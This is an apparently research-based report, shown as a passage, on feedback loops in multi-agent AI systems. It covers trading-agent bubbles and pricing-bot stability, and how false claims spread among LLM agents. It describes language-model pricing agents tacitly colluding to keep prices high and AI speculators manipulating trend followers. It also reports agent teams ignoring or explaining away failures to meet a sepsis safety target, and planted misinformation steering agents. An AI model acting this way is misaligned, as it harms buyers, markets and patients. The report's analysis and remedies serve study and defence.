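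Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, got less reassuring results from a similar simulated auction. Their language-model agents expected recent price changes to continue, and their markets reproduced well-known patterns from human bubble experiments. Changing the prompt to strengthen or weaken particular habits of reasoning made the bubbles significantly larger or smaller. A loop multiplier measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to the same model with a different prompt. The models used by Hansen and Lee and by Henning and colleagues are also several generations behind those available in late 2026.

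### More capable models behave more alike

Newer models may bring a different risk. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analyst opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value explained, then compared the remainders across models. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, whether or not the same company had made both. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be with 21 independent pairs.

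Similarity between the models limits how much diversification can help. If the leftovers were independent, averaging over more models would make them cancel. But according to Ross and colleagues, the variance of their average can't fall below 0.010, about half the variance for a single model.

They then simulated a market in which a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite that received a noisy estimate of the true value. The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With no random traders left, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini, which traded most strongly against the gap, and 2.10 for Sonnet, which traded least. The agents affected each other through the price,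 but they traded against its errors, so a stronger response kept the price more accurate, as passivity predicts.

In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to use a lower figure. The average error in markets with only language-model agents was five to seven times that in markets with only random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward the true value, compared with 100% for all three models when the comments were neutral.

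Ross and colleagues place their work closest to research on common exposure, where one shock hits many institutions at once. The misinformation test fits that description. Every agent read the false comments directly and would have sold even without seeing what the others did, so the selling was a common reaction to the comments. The feedback loop through the price may even have remained stable, because agents that think a $120 share is worth about $90 will push the price down toward $90 but have a reason to stop there.

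### A model of automated wealth management

Kohli's wealth-management model separates the two effects. Many clients' agents invest in 20 large US companies, with market movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and don't run on language models, but Kohli matched the similarity of their opinions to measurements of real language models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues. Many of the agents also sell shares when volatility rises or losses pass a limit.

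Kohli finds that when agents manage 1% of the market, they cause a fall of more than 0.62% in only 1% of five-day periods. That threshold rises to 1.41% when they manage 5% of the market and 2.16% when they manage 15%. Agents that check risk every day and trade immediately cause a fall about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as an automated adviser does if it has the same opinions but reviews each client monthly.

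Using ten equally popular model providers instead of one dominant provider made no measurable difference. Opinions mostly led agents to swap one share for another, not to leave the market. Giving clients different settings for their risk rules cut the fall by 52%, for much the same reason that spreading out stop-loss limits helps. Provider diversity did help when a false signal affected one provider. The resulting fall was 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

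Little of this selling seems to come from agents amplifying each other. Most agents apparently sold because they saw the same rise in volatility. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which every client had risk rules, price impact stayed proportional to selling and agents held up to 20% of the market. Even there, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which would make a shock about 6% larger. Leaving loop gain out of Kohli's risk index didn't make its forecasts worse either. The loop gain estimate may be too low, though, because it relates each day's trades to the previous day's price change, while the risk rules respond to volatility and losses that build up over longer periods.

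Agents that react the same way can still do serious damage. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall from peak to trough was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of the 2008 crash, it was 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. The model leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders could cushion the fall or profit by selling first.

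### Speculators who exploit trend followers

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and a co-author, Ji, examine the second possibility. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes their work as research on how AI speculators could manipulate trend-following investors. The abstract in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market with trend followers, a few well-informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct prices.

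When speculators buy heavily at the same time, they raise the price. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, which raises it further. The speculators then sell together at the higher price, and the price drops sharply. They can also do the reverse and push a price too low. In Goldstein (2026), a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, the speculators are algorithms that plan ahead and learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them.

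*Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) describes a 1990 theory of the same basic strategy, in which rational speculators buy on good news because they expect trend followers to buy later. Dou, Goldstein and Ji add learning agents that discover a coordinated version on their own. This is a real feedback loop, because the trend followers respond to a price that both groups move, but it occurs in a theoretical model that assumes trend followers are present. It also weakens the hope that profit-seeking agents will dampen instability when necessary. Here they create the disturbance because others will amplify it, and in Aldridge's model they join the herd for a similar reason.

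### How much trading AI agents do today

Fixed-rule programs have been a large part of some markets for years. In the three days before the 2010 crash, an average of 15 high-frequency accounts made up about 34% of E-mini volume. No comparable figure exists for trading firms' use of autonomous agents that run on language models. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. But asking a chatbot about a share is very different from letting an agent trade without approval. Kohli notes that data on trading by such agents don't yet exist at scale, so nobody can choose a realistic Φ for them in the one-line model.

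The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building a simulator with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study this question. In *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their choices with those of rule-based managers under controlled conditions. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way when its page was last updated on 4 June 2026, and the page included no results.

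## Do pricing bots amplify each other?

Pricing bots, programs that set sellers' prices, often react to one another, but they seldom drive prices up without limit. More often, prices settle, sometimes well above the competitive level, or fall and jump back up in cycles. Stability theory mostly deals with runaway prices, while most of the evidence of harm to buyers concerns prices that settle too high.

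### A stable price can be a bad price

Suppose two sellers' programs follow the same rule, where a is a fixed amount and b is the fraction of the other seller's price that each adds to it:

p1 = a + b·p2

p2 = a + b·p1

The loop gain is b², so disturbances die out if b is between −1 and 1. Both prices then settle at a/(1 − b). With a at $2:

| b | Loop gain | Settled price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $2 |
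| 0.5 | 0.25 | $4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | $10 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | $20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $200 |
| 1 | 1 | None: each new price is $2 above the last |

Raising b from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the price where the bots settle, but the loop stays stable, and a pricing error shrinks by 19% a round. The small-gain condition limits how far prices stray from that settled level, but not the level itself, which also depends on a.

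Weaker reactions are certain to mean lower prices, as in the table, only if a stays the same. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) analyses two sellers with no costs, each of which sells 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If each program picks the most profitable response to its rival's current price, its rule is "$0.50 plus half the rival's price", and both prices settle at $1. If both programs instead use "$1 plus a third of the rival's price", the loop gain falls from 0.25 to 0.11, but prices settle at $1.50, which is what a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge.

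Neither seller gains by leaving this arrangement. If one cuts its price to $1.25, the rival's program lowers its own to about $1.42, and the first seller's profit falls from 1.50 to 1.46. Had the rival stayed at $1.50, the cut would have raised that profit to 1.56. The rival's reaction is weak and very stable, but it removes the reward for cutting prices.

### How real retailers react

Brown and MacKay also recorded hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings.

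When one of the Sunday retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer made about 0.8 more changes to its own price for that product over the next three days, on top of its usual 5.7. The second fastest made 0.3 more, on top of its usual 0.9. These figures are counts of price changes, not measures of their size, so they show that a link exists but don't give a value for b. The link in the other direction is slow because a Sunday retailer can't respond until the following Sunday.

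Some companies may have measured how their rivals react. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it used a secret algorithm to find products on which rivals tended to match its prices. In the linear model, the rival's b is close to 1 for those products.

Pricing bots that react to rivals don't always raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that the use of pricing algorithms was more strongly associated with lower prices when it was harder for shoppers to search.

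### Do slower reactions soften competition?

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a program that always stays $3 below its rival. The rival has little reason to cut its price, because a cut can't win it customers, so the program may be worse for shoppers than it sounds.

In Brown and MacKay's model, what matters is whether one seller is slower than the other:

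| Who can change prices faster | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| One seller, with half the sales coming after it reacts | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| One seller, which reacts instantly | $1.50 | $1.25 |

The slower seller knows that the faster one will undercut whatever price it sets, so it doesn't compete hard on price. It doesn't react at all between its own updates, so there is no feedback loop that could become unstable, but buyers still pay more. Both sellers earn more. In the middle row, profits are 1.08 for the slower seller and 1.21 for the faster one, compared with 1 each when their speeds match. Two equally fast sellers would each have a reason to slow down, as long as the other didn't.

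The real prices fit this pattern. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the two Sunday retailers charged 28% and 33% more. Differences in shipping costs didn't explain most of the gap, though differences in customers might. In Brown and MacKay's model, fitted to the data, average prices were 5% higher than if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously.

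Slowing every seller equally would avoid this problem, but two equally fast programs could still keep prices at $1.50 by using the "$1 plus a third" rule.

### Undercutting and resetting

Some pricing programs make prices cycle endlessly instead of settling or running away. Suppose two sellers take turns, and each undercuts the other by 5%. When the next cut would take the price below $10, the seller whose turn it is goes back to $20. Each cycle lasts 14 turns, and the posted prices average $14.64. The small-gain theorem doesn't apply here, because the sudden jump near $10 means the programs have no finite gain.

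Ending either the resets or the undercutting would stop this cycle and make the price stable, but only ending the resets would help buyers. The price would then fall until it reached the sellers' costs, whereas without the undercutting it would stay at $20.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by 16.9%, while market prices fell by 9.7%. Software companies responded with resets, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a reset strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. Price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. The paper's model suggests that they could become more common, and that the average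 price over a cycle would be the monopoly price.

Learning programs can develop similar cycles without being programmed to. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated two sellers that took turns setting prices, using Q-learning to maximise their own long-run profit. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended at a fixed price above the competitive level, and neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs, it was the monopoly price. With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended this way. In most, prices fell slowly and then jumped, and the same program always made the costly jump while the other benefited.

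Klein then forced one program to cut its price in each of the 241 monopoly runs. The other program cut its price too, and prices fell for a few turns before returning to the monopoly level. The program that cut first lost more than it gained. The system recovered well from the disturbance, but buyers got a discount only while the disturbance lasted.

Siegieda (2026) reran Klein's model and found that runs with a stable monopoly price and runs with volatile cycles could have similar average prices, so averages can hide the volatility. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulated sellers that learn and found that those that put enough weight on future profits charged the same high price whether demand was strong or weak.

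*Artificial Collusion* concludes, however, that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes too slowly to matter to a firm. Klein's programs took 500,000 turns in the runs described above, or 57 years at one turn an hour. Klein suggests that firms could first train such programs in simulation.

### Sellers that run on language models

Language models don't need that training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and the ability to communicate only through prices. They ran each of two prompts 21 times. One prompt repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The general result held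 with GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues also measured how much each price followed the previous round's prices, which makes a rough loop gain possible:

| Prompt | Response to rival's last price | Response to own last price | Estimated gain | Estimated loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats profit goal | 0.103 | 0.484 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Mentions that lower prices sell more | 0.022 | 0.280 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

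An agent's gain is its response to the rival divided by one minus its response to its own last price. The division accounts for effects that carry over from round to round. Both loop gains are far below 1, but they are calculated from average responses, and the small-gain theorem requires the largest response. An agent that usually ignores its rival could still start a price war after an unusually deep cut.

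Reasoning about avoiding price wars helped keep the agents' prices up. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

The same language model can produce quite different outcomes depending on what information it gets and how often it revises its pricing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest got all the customers. When the agents got both sellers' full price history and set a new price every round, prices stayed high and consumers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. Consumers kept 95% when the agents got only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds.

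Buyers did better here with slower, less informed agents. The two set-ups differed in several ways, but tests in a related market suggested that information was an important cause. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half.

Hiding prices from an agent can also replace high, stable prices with lower ones that cycle. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw everything with one that worked from summaries. When both could see the other's price, the market settled at about 0.356, just under the ceiling of 0.36. When the second agent couldn't see the first's price, prices cycled and averaged about 0.26. Competitive prices would have been about 0.13 or less. Each result comes from a single run.

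In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), another remedy, telling agents to avoid collusion, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost, without causing cycles. Relying on a mixture of models looks less safe. The same paper found that some differences between agents weakened collusion, but differences in model size could strengthen it because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion.

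### Shopping agents that chase the cheapest provider

Buyers' agents can create a feedback loop too. In an invented example, 100 shopping agents each buy an hour of computing per round from provider A or provider B. Each provider charges $10 plus 10 cents for every customer it has, so each agent would pay $15 if they split evenly.

Suppose A starts with 52 customers and B with 48, which makes their prices $15.20 and $14.80. Every agent switches to B, whose price jumps to $20 while A's falls to $10. In the next round they all switch to A for the $10 price but end up paying $20, and the cycle repeats forever. With more providers, and prices that take time to fall back, the agents would move on to the next provider instead of returning to the one they had just left.

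One agent that switched alone would move each price by only 10 cents. The prices swing because all the agents switch at once. If instead only m agents switch for each dollar of difference between the prices, each round multiplies that difference by 1 − 0.2m. The swings die out if m is below 10, or below 5 if the agents see prices that are one round old.

Prices are much steadier if only a random tenth of the agents check them each round. Even if all of those agents go to the cheaper provider, prices stay within about 26 cents of $15. But slower reactions also soften competition in this market. If A then doubled its basic charge to $20, it would still have 59% of its customers after five rounds, whereas it would lose them all immediately if every agent checked every round. Requiring a saving of at least $2 before an agent switches would also calm the market, but it would soften competition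 too, because a provider could charge almost $2 more than its rival without losing anyone.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this loop, in which many agents act on a market signal that their own actions change.

### How often prices run away, and what stops them

Nobody seems to have counted runaway prices, but several facts suggest they are rare. Klein cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry in which most online retailers tracked competitors' prices, and two thirds of those adjusted their own automatically. If this often led to runaway prices, shoppers would notice. Yet Klein's paper and Brown and MacKay's still used the Amazon booksellers' $24 million book as their example about a decade later.

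Lost sales usually limit how far prices rise, because a program that accounts for profit can lower its price once buyers stop buying. The booksellers' rules were based only on each other's prices. Bichler and colleagues produced a small runaway by removing this limit in a simulation where buyers would pay any price up to a ceiling. They paired a language-model agent with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3, the agent matched the program's price, so the two split the customers. The program counted its share as a sale and raised its price another step, and the agent followed. Both prices reached the ceiling in round 21 and stayed there. This is the case in the last row of the linear model's table, where errors don't grow but the price keeps rising by a fixed amount.

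Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools let sellers set a minimum and a maximum price. A limit set by one seller is enough to stop a loop between two. If the bookseller that undercut its rival had set a maximum of $200, the rival's program would have stopped at about $254. If two programs each charged 98% of the other's price, a minimum of $8 on one would stop the other at $7.84.

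A price ceiling limits both runaway prices and prices that settle too high. With a = $2 and b = 0.9, a $12 ceiling on both sellers would lower the settled price from $20 to $12. But a ceiling helps buyers only if it is close to the competitive price, and sellers who choose their own ceilings have little reason to set them there. A price floor protects sellers from a collapse, but if they all choose similar floors, it also limits how far competition can lower prices. The Sling lists similar floors, delayed reactions and matching without undercutting among the ways repricing programs can avoid price wars, and all three can make prices steadier.

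## Do language-model agents amplify each other's errors?

Language-model agents readily repeat each other's errors, and in several experiments a false claim planted in one agent reached nearly the whole group within a few rounds. But copying alone can spread a claim to everyone, without any feedback loop, and the spread has to stop once every agent holds the claim. In ordinary runs, where nothing was planted, errors have grown little or not at all. A group is therefore more likely to settle on something false than to keep amplifying its errors.

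### How a claim spreads from agent to agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. A table A records who reads whom, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j's messages, and a 0 otherwise. The number β is the probability that one message containing the claim makes its reader adopt it, and δ is the rate at which agents holding the claim drop it each round. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its work relies on it, even if it never repeats it. If s is the probability that an agent holds the claim, then

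s next round = (1 − δ)·s + (1 − s)·(probability that at least one message persuades the agent)

While the claim is still rare, hardly any agent receives it from two sources at once, so the last bracket is roughly β times the sum of s over the agents it reads. The factor 1 − s is close to 1. For the whole group, this gives

s next round ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)·s

where s is now the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. In the long run, each round multiplies the list by 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. A rare claim therefore spreads when

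βρ(A) > δ

This is the small-gain condition with the inequality reversed. If an agent reads one other agent, and that other agent holds the claim with a small, constant probability, the reader's probability of holding it settles at β/δ times that value. Each link therefore has a gain of β/δ, and the spectral radius of the gain matrix is βρ(A)/δ. The claim dies out exactly when this radius is below 1.

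### Agents that almost never correct

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five language-model agents and recorded whose messages contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement. The values of ρ(A) below follow from who reads whom:

| Arrangement | ρ(A) | β | δ | βρ(A) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub and four others, linked both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
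| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

Correction is so weak that a claim can spread even if agents have only a slight tendency to copy each other. When every agent reads every other, a claim spreads if β, which measures this tendency, is above about 0.006. The fitted value is about 60 times that. An agent that has adopted the claim and hears nothing more about it has an even chance of still holding it 27 rounds later.

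Better correction alone wouldn't stop the claim from spreading in the first two arrangements, where βρ(A) is greater than 1. Even if every agent dropped the claim every round (δ = 1, its maximum), the others would keep passing it back. The agents would also have to copy less readily or read fewer messages.

These rates probably underestimate how often agents correct real errors. The codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it. When it reached all five agents early, Xie and colleagues also counted it as present in every remaining round, so the data could not show any later correction. When they also fitted the model to logs of planted false claims, the estimates of δ varied a lot. Two fits gave 0 and 0.08 for the software framework LangGraph, and 0.002 and 0.10 for another framework, AutoGen.

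In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent instructions containing an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of six popular frameworks for building agent teams, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some teams included an agent assigned to review the others' work.

### Spread without a loop

The criterion fails for the one-way chain. The chain's spectral radius is 0, so βρ(A) is below δ and the claim shouldn't grow, yet it reached 92% of the agents. The spectral radius describes only the long run, and a claim can cross a five-agent chain in four handovers, each of which succeeds about 92% of the time. In the model, the claim eventually dies out, but the chain's first agent takes about 138 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped it. This is the same temporary growth that earlier examples showed in stable systems,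 and here it lasts far longer than the task.

Adding links back up the chain cannot lower the spectral radius. But when Xie and colleagues added a few such links at random, the codeword reached only 82% of the agents, so the criterion doesn't reliably rank arrangements either.

How far a claim spreads also depends on where it starts, which a single number for the whole network can't capture. In two frameworks built around a hub, a claim that started at the hub infected every agent. When it started with one of the workers, the infection rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. The network was the same wherever the claim started, so the hub must often not have passed on what a worker told it, whereas in the model every link copies equally well. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a guarantee for deployment.

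In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) found that a measure based on the spectral radius was even more misleading for the chain. Copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, updated a record containing a number, a letter and a level over 12 steps. In the chain, one agent handled each step. In the star, four agents proposed updates and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticised each other's proposals and then voted. The measure was 1 for the chain and 10 for the star and mesh, so the chain should have been the most stable. But the chain's total error averaged 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

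Parks and Alharthi attribute the result to a small random error that every agent adds. Averaging four agents' answers halves these errors, while a chain passes each one on in full. Their model therefore predicts twice as much error in a chain as with averaging, and the measured ratios were about 1.7 and 1.8. This is consistent with the small-gain theorem, which limits how much a network amplifies disturbances but doesn't limit how many its agents create.

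The evidence is thin. It covers one model, one task and three arrangements, and a random ranking of three arrangements has a one in six chance of matching the predicted ranking. Averaging also helps less if the agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may well do.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate corruption

A planted codeword shows how fast something can spread, but not whether agents' own mistakes grow. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions and read each other's answers over five rounds. Without interference, the share of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times the share in the first according to one table, and 1.00 times according to another, so the agents' own errors didn't grow.

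Errors grew when Jamshidi corrupted part of the system. They grew by a factor of 1.28 when one corrupted agent planted false claims, and by a factor of 1.45 when the tool that checked claims was biased toward accepting false ones. In tests with corruption, the factor rose from 1.18 with three agents to 1.61 with twelve.

Even 1.45 amounts to growth of only about 10% a round, but Xie and colleagues' fitted values imply that a rare claim more than doubles each round when five agents all read each other. The difference is probably due in part to the task, because an agent that knows the answer to a question can reject a false answer but has no way to refute a codeword.

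The direction of Jamshidi's results is more credible than their size. For the biased checker, the round-by-round figures rise from 8.9% to 16.4%, which is a factor of 1.84, not 1.45. The experiment also doesn't test Jamshidi's theory, in which errors die out if the spectral radius of a matrix of influences is below 1. The results give only a "reproduction number", the average total influence on an agent, which can be below 1 even when some agents keep amplifying each other's errors. If two of six agents enlarge each other's errors by 20% a round and the other four influence nobody, the average is 0.4 but the spectral radius is 1.2. With two corrupted agents, false claims increased even though the reported number was about 0.8.

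### Error factors by team structure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared team structures across 260 combinations of model, structure and task. When agents worked separately and the system combined their results, errors in the record of their work grew 17.2-fold. With a central coordinator that checked the work first, errors grew 4.4-fold.

Kim and colleagues' larger factor, 17.2, is for agents that never read each other's messages, so it can't be mutual amplification. More agents have more opportunities to make a mistake that nobody catches. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents fail independently and one failure spoils the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. For example, three agents that each fail 5% of the time spoil 14.3% of results, or 2.9 times as many as one agent.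 A ratio of 17.2 would take at least 18 agents, so Kim and colleagues' factor probably isn't a simple ratio of failure rates.

A coordinator that catches a fraction d of the errors multiplies the limit by 1 − d. On this reasoning, the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 corresponds to catching about three quarters of the errors. But checking also has drawbacks. Central coordination improved performance by 81% on financial analysis, but every team structure did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last.

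### Agents in conversation

Conversations between agents contain a feedback loop, because each agent's message shapes the next reply. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted every message into a list of numbers representing its content to measure distances between messages.

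When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages ended up in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, their last messages were on average 24% closer together than their characteristic regions. The results ranged from 68% closer for two small GPT models to slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

The models didn't influence each other equally. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way toward its partners' usual end points, whereas GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Partners also picked up Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation. Most models stopped between their own usual end point and their partner's, as they would in a damped loop, instead of overshooting. But they also drifted sideways by about 80% of the distance between those points, so the debates did more than average two positions.

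The agents' opinions didn't consistently become more extreme. Some models moved toward neutral, GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok's views stayed strong throughout. This is evidence against runaway polarisation, at least over 20 turns.

Some conversations seem to amplify a tendency before they settle. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One suggested explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If so, the loop gain for that tone would have been above 1 until the messages had shrunk to a few symbols and the tone could grow no stronger.

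Instructions can determine whether a model's output settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a model its own output. When the model was told to paraphrase, the text settled around one meaning, but when it was told to negate, the meaning kept shifting. Tacheny saw no cycles, although Ko and Geiping cite earlier research in which repeated paraphrasing came to alternate between two wordings. Both findings may be right, because a measure of meaning would barely change when the text switched between two wordings that mean the same thing.

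Tacheny also points out that nobody can verify the assumptions of classical stability theorems for text loops. One such assumption, required by the small-gain theorem, is finite gain, a limit on how much the output changes when the input does.

A conversation between agents eventually ends if each message triggers fewer than one reply on average. If five agents share a chat and each answers 20% of the others' messages, every message triggers 0.8 replies on average, and the exchange ends after about five messages on average. At 30%, every message triggers 1.2 replies and the traffic keeps growing. When two agents always answer each other, every message triggers exactly one reply, so their conversation continues forever without speeding up. The nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* looked like this, but a user kept prompting it.

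### Agreement on a falsehood is stable

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and two agents start with 60 and 80. Each round, both move a quarter of the way toward the other's answer. Their answers become 65 and 75, then 67.5 and 72.5, and settle at 70. The disagreement halves every round, so the loop looks well damped if we measure only disagreement, but the average error stays at 30.

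Agents can reach a stable agreement on a false answer, much as pricing bots can settle at a stable price that is too high. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk as conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

In Xie and colleagues' model, with the values fitted for five agents that all read each other, the only stable state is one in which about 97% hold the false claim. The state in which nobody holds it is unstable because even a rare claim spreads. If someone persuades four of the five agents to drop the claim, the model predicts that the share holding it will rise from 20% to 49%, 78%, 92% and 96% over the next four rounds. The model probably overstates the problem because it doesn't let corrections spread from agent to agent as errors do.

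Correcting early should therefore help, although the evidence that groups become harder to correct over time is weak. In one test, Xie and colleagues found that errors had affected 1.0 rounds of work when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. But this measure counts the faulty work done before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents were equally easy to correct at any point.

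A useful stability test would measure how far each agent is from the right answer. That is possible with exam questions, but people often use agents because they don't have the answer. Disagreement between agents is much easier to measure, but it can fall to zero while the error stays the same.

### Do agents in teams correct less?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents working in a team often fail to act on problems they would deal with if working alone. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Catching that many cases cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying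 within budget.

A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. The table shows how much smaller a share of sepsis cases the team's program caught:

| Model | Difference from a single agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
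| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The stronger models did worse here, but that wasn't a general rule. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. A coder working on one part of the program may never run the whole thing, and so never see that it misses patients. Coders who do see it may treat it as someone else's problem. The agents in the team checked less often for failures of the whole system, and when they found one, they more often ignored it or explained it away.

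In control-theory terms, the team lost damping. The coders couldn't message one another, so amplification among them can't explain the gap. If the finding carries over to factual errors, a correction rate measured on a single agent will overstate how often the same agent corrects errors in a team. Extending the finding this way is an inference, because Srinivasan and colleagues measured how agents traded safety against cost, not how often they corrected false statements.

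Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, though a group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. On the sepsis task, the only reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. Extra messages between agents seem to matter less than whether one of them is responsible for acting on a problem.

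### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' remedy screens the agents' messages without changing the team's structure. Their software splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through, but if a claim contradicts the record, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Three settings handle claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. The one that needs the least computation forwards them with a warning label, a middle setting checks those from influential agents, and the strictest checks them all.

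They tested it on three frameworks by planting false claims and examining the final product:

| Protection | Products free of the false claim | Tokens per usable, uninfected product |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Message tracking, cheapest setting | 89% | 21,227 |
| Message tracking, middle setting | 93% | 30,844 |
| Message tracking, strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 |

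The 89% is an average. In the worst combination of framework and claim, the cheapest setting kept only 58% of products clean. That setting also took about 150 seconds per usable product, compared with 92 seconds when agents reviewed their own messages.

Most of the benefit depended on blocking false claims. When the software identified them but didn't block them, only 3% of products were clean, about the same as with no protection.

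Message tracking slows the spread of a claim but does not meet the model's stability condition. In LangGraph, the setting with the least overhead cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the final share of infected agents fell from 80% to 18%. But βρ(A) was still 0.12 above δ, so the number of agents holding a rare claim would grow by about 12% a round, doubling roughly every six rounds instead of every one and a half. This slowdown helps a lot in a task that takes a handful of rounds, but in a project that runs for weeks the claim could still reach every agent.

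## Can an opaque agent's gain or passivity be measured?

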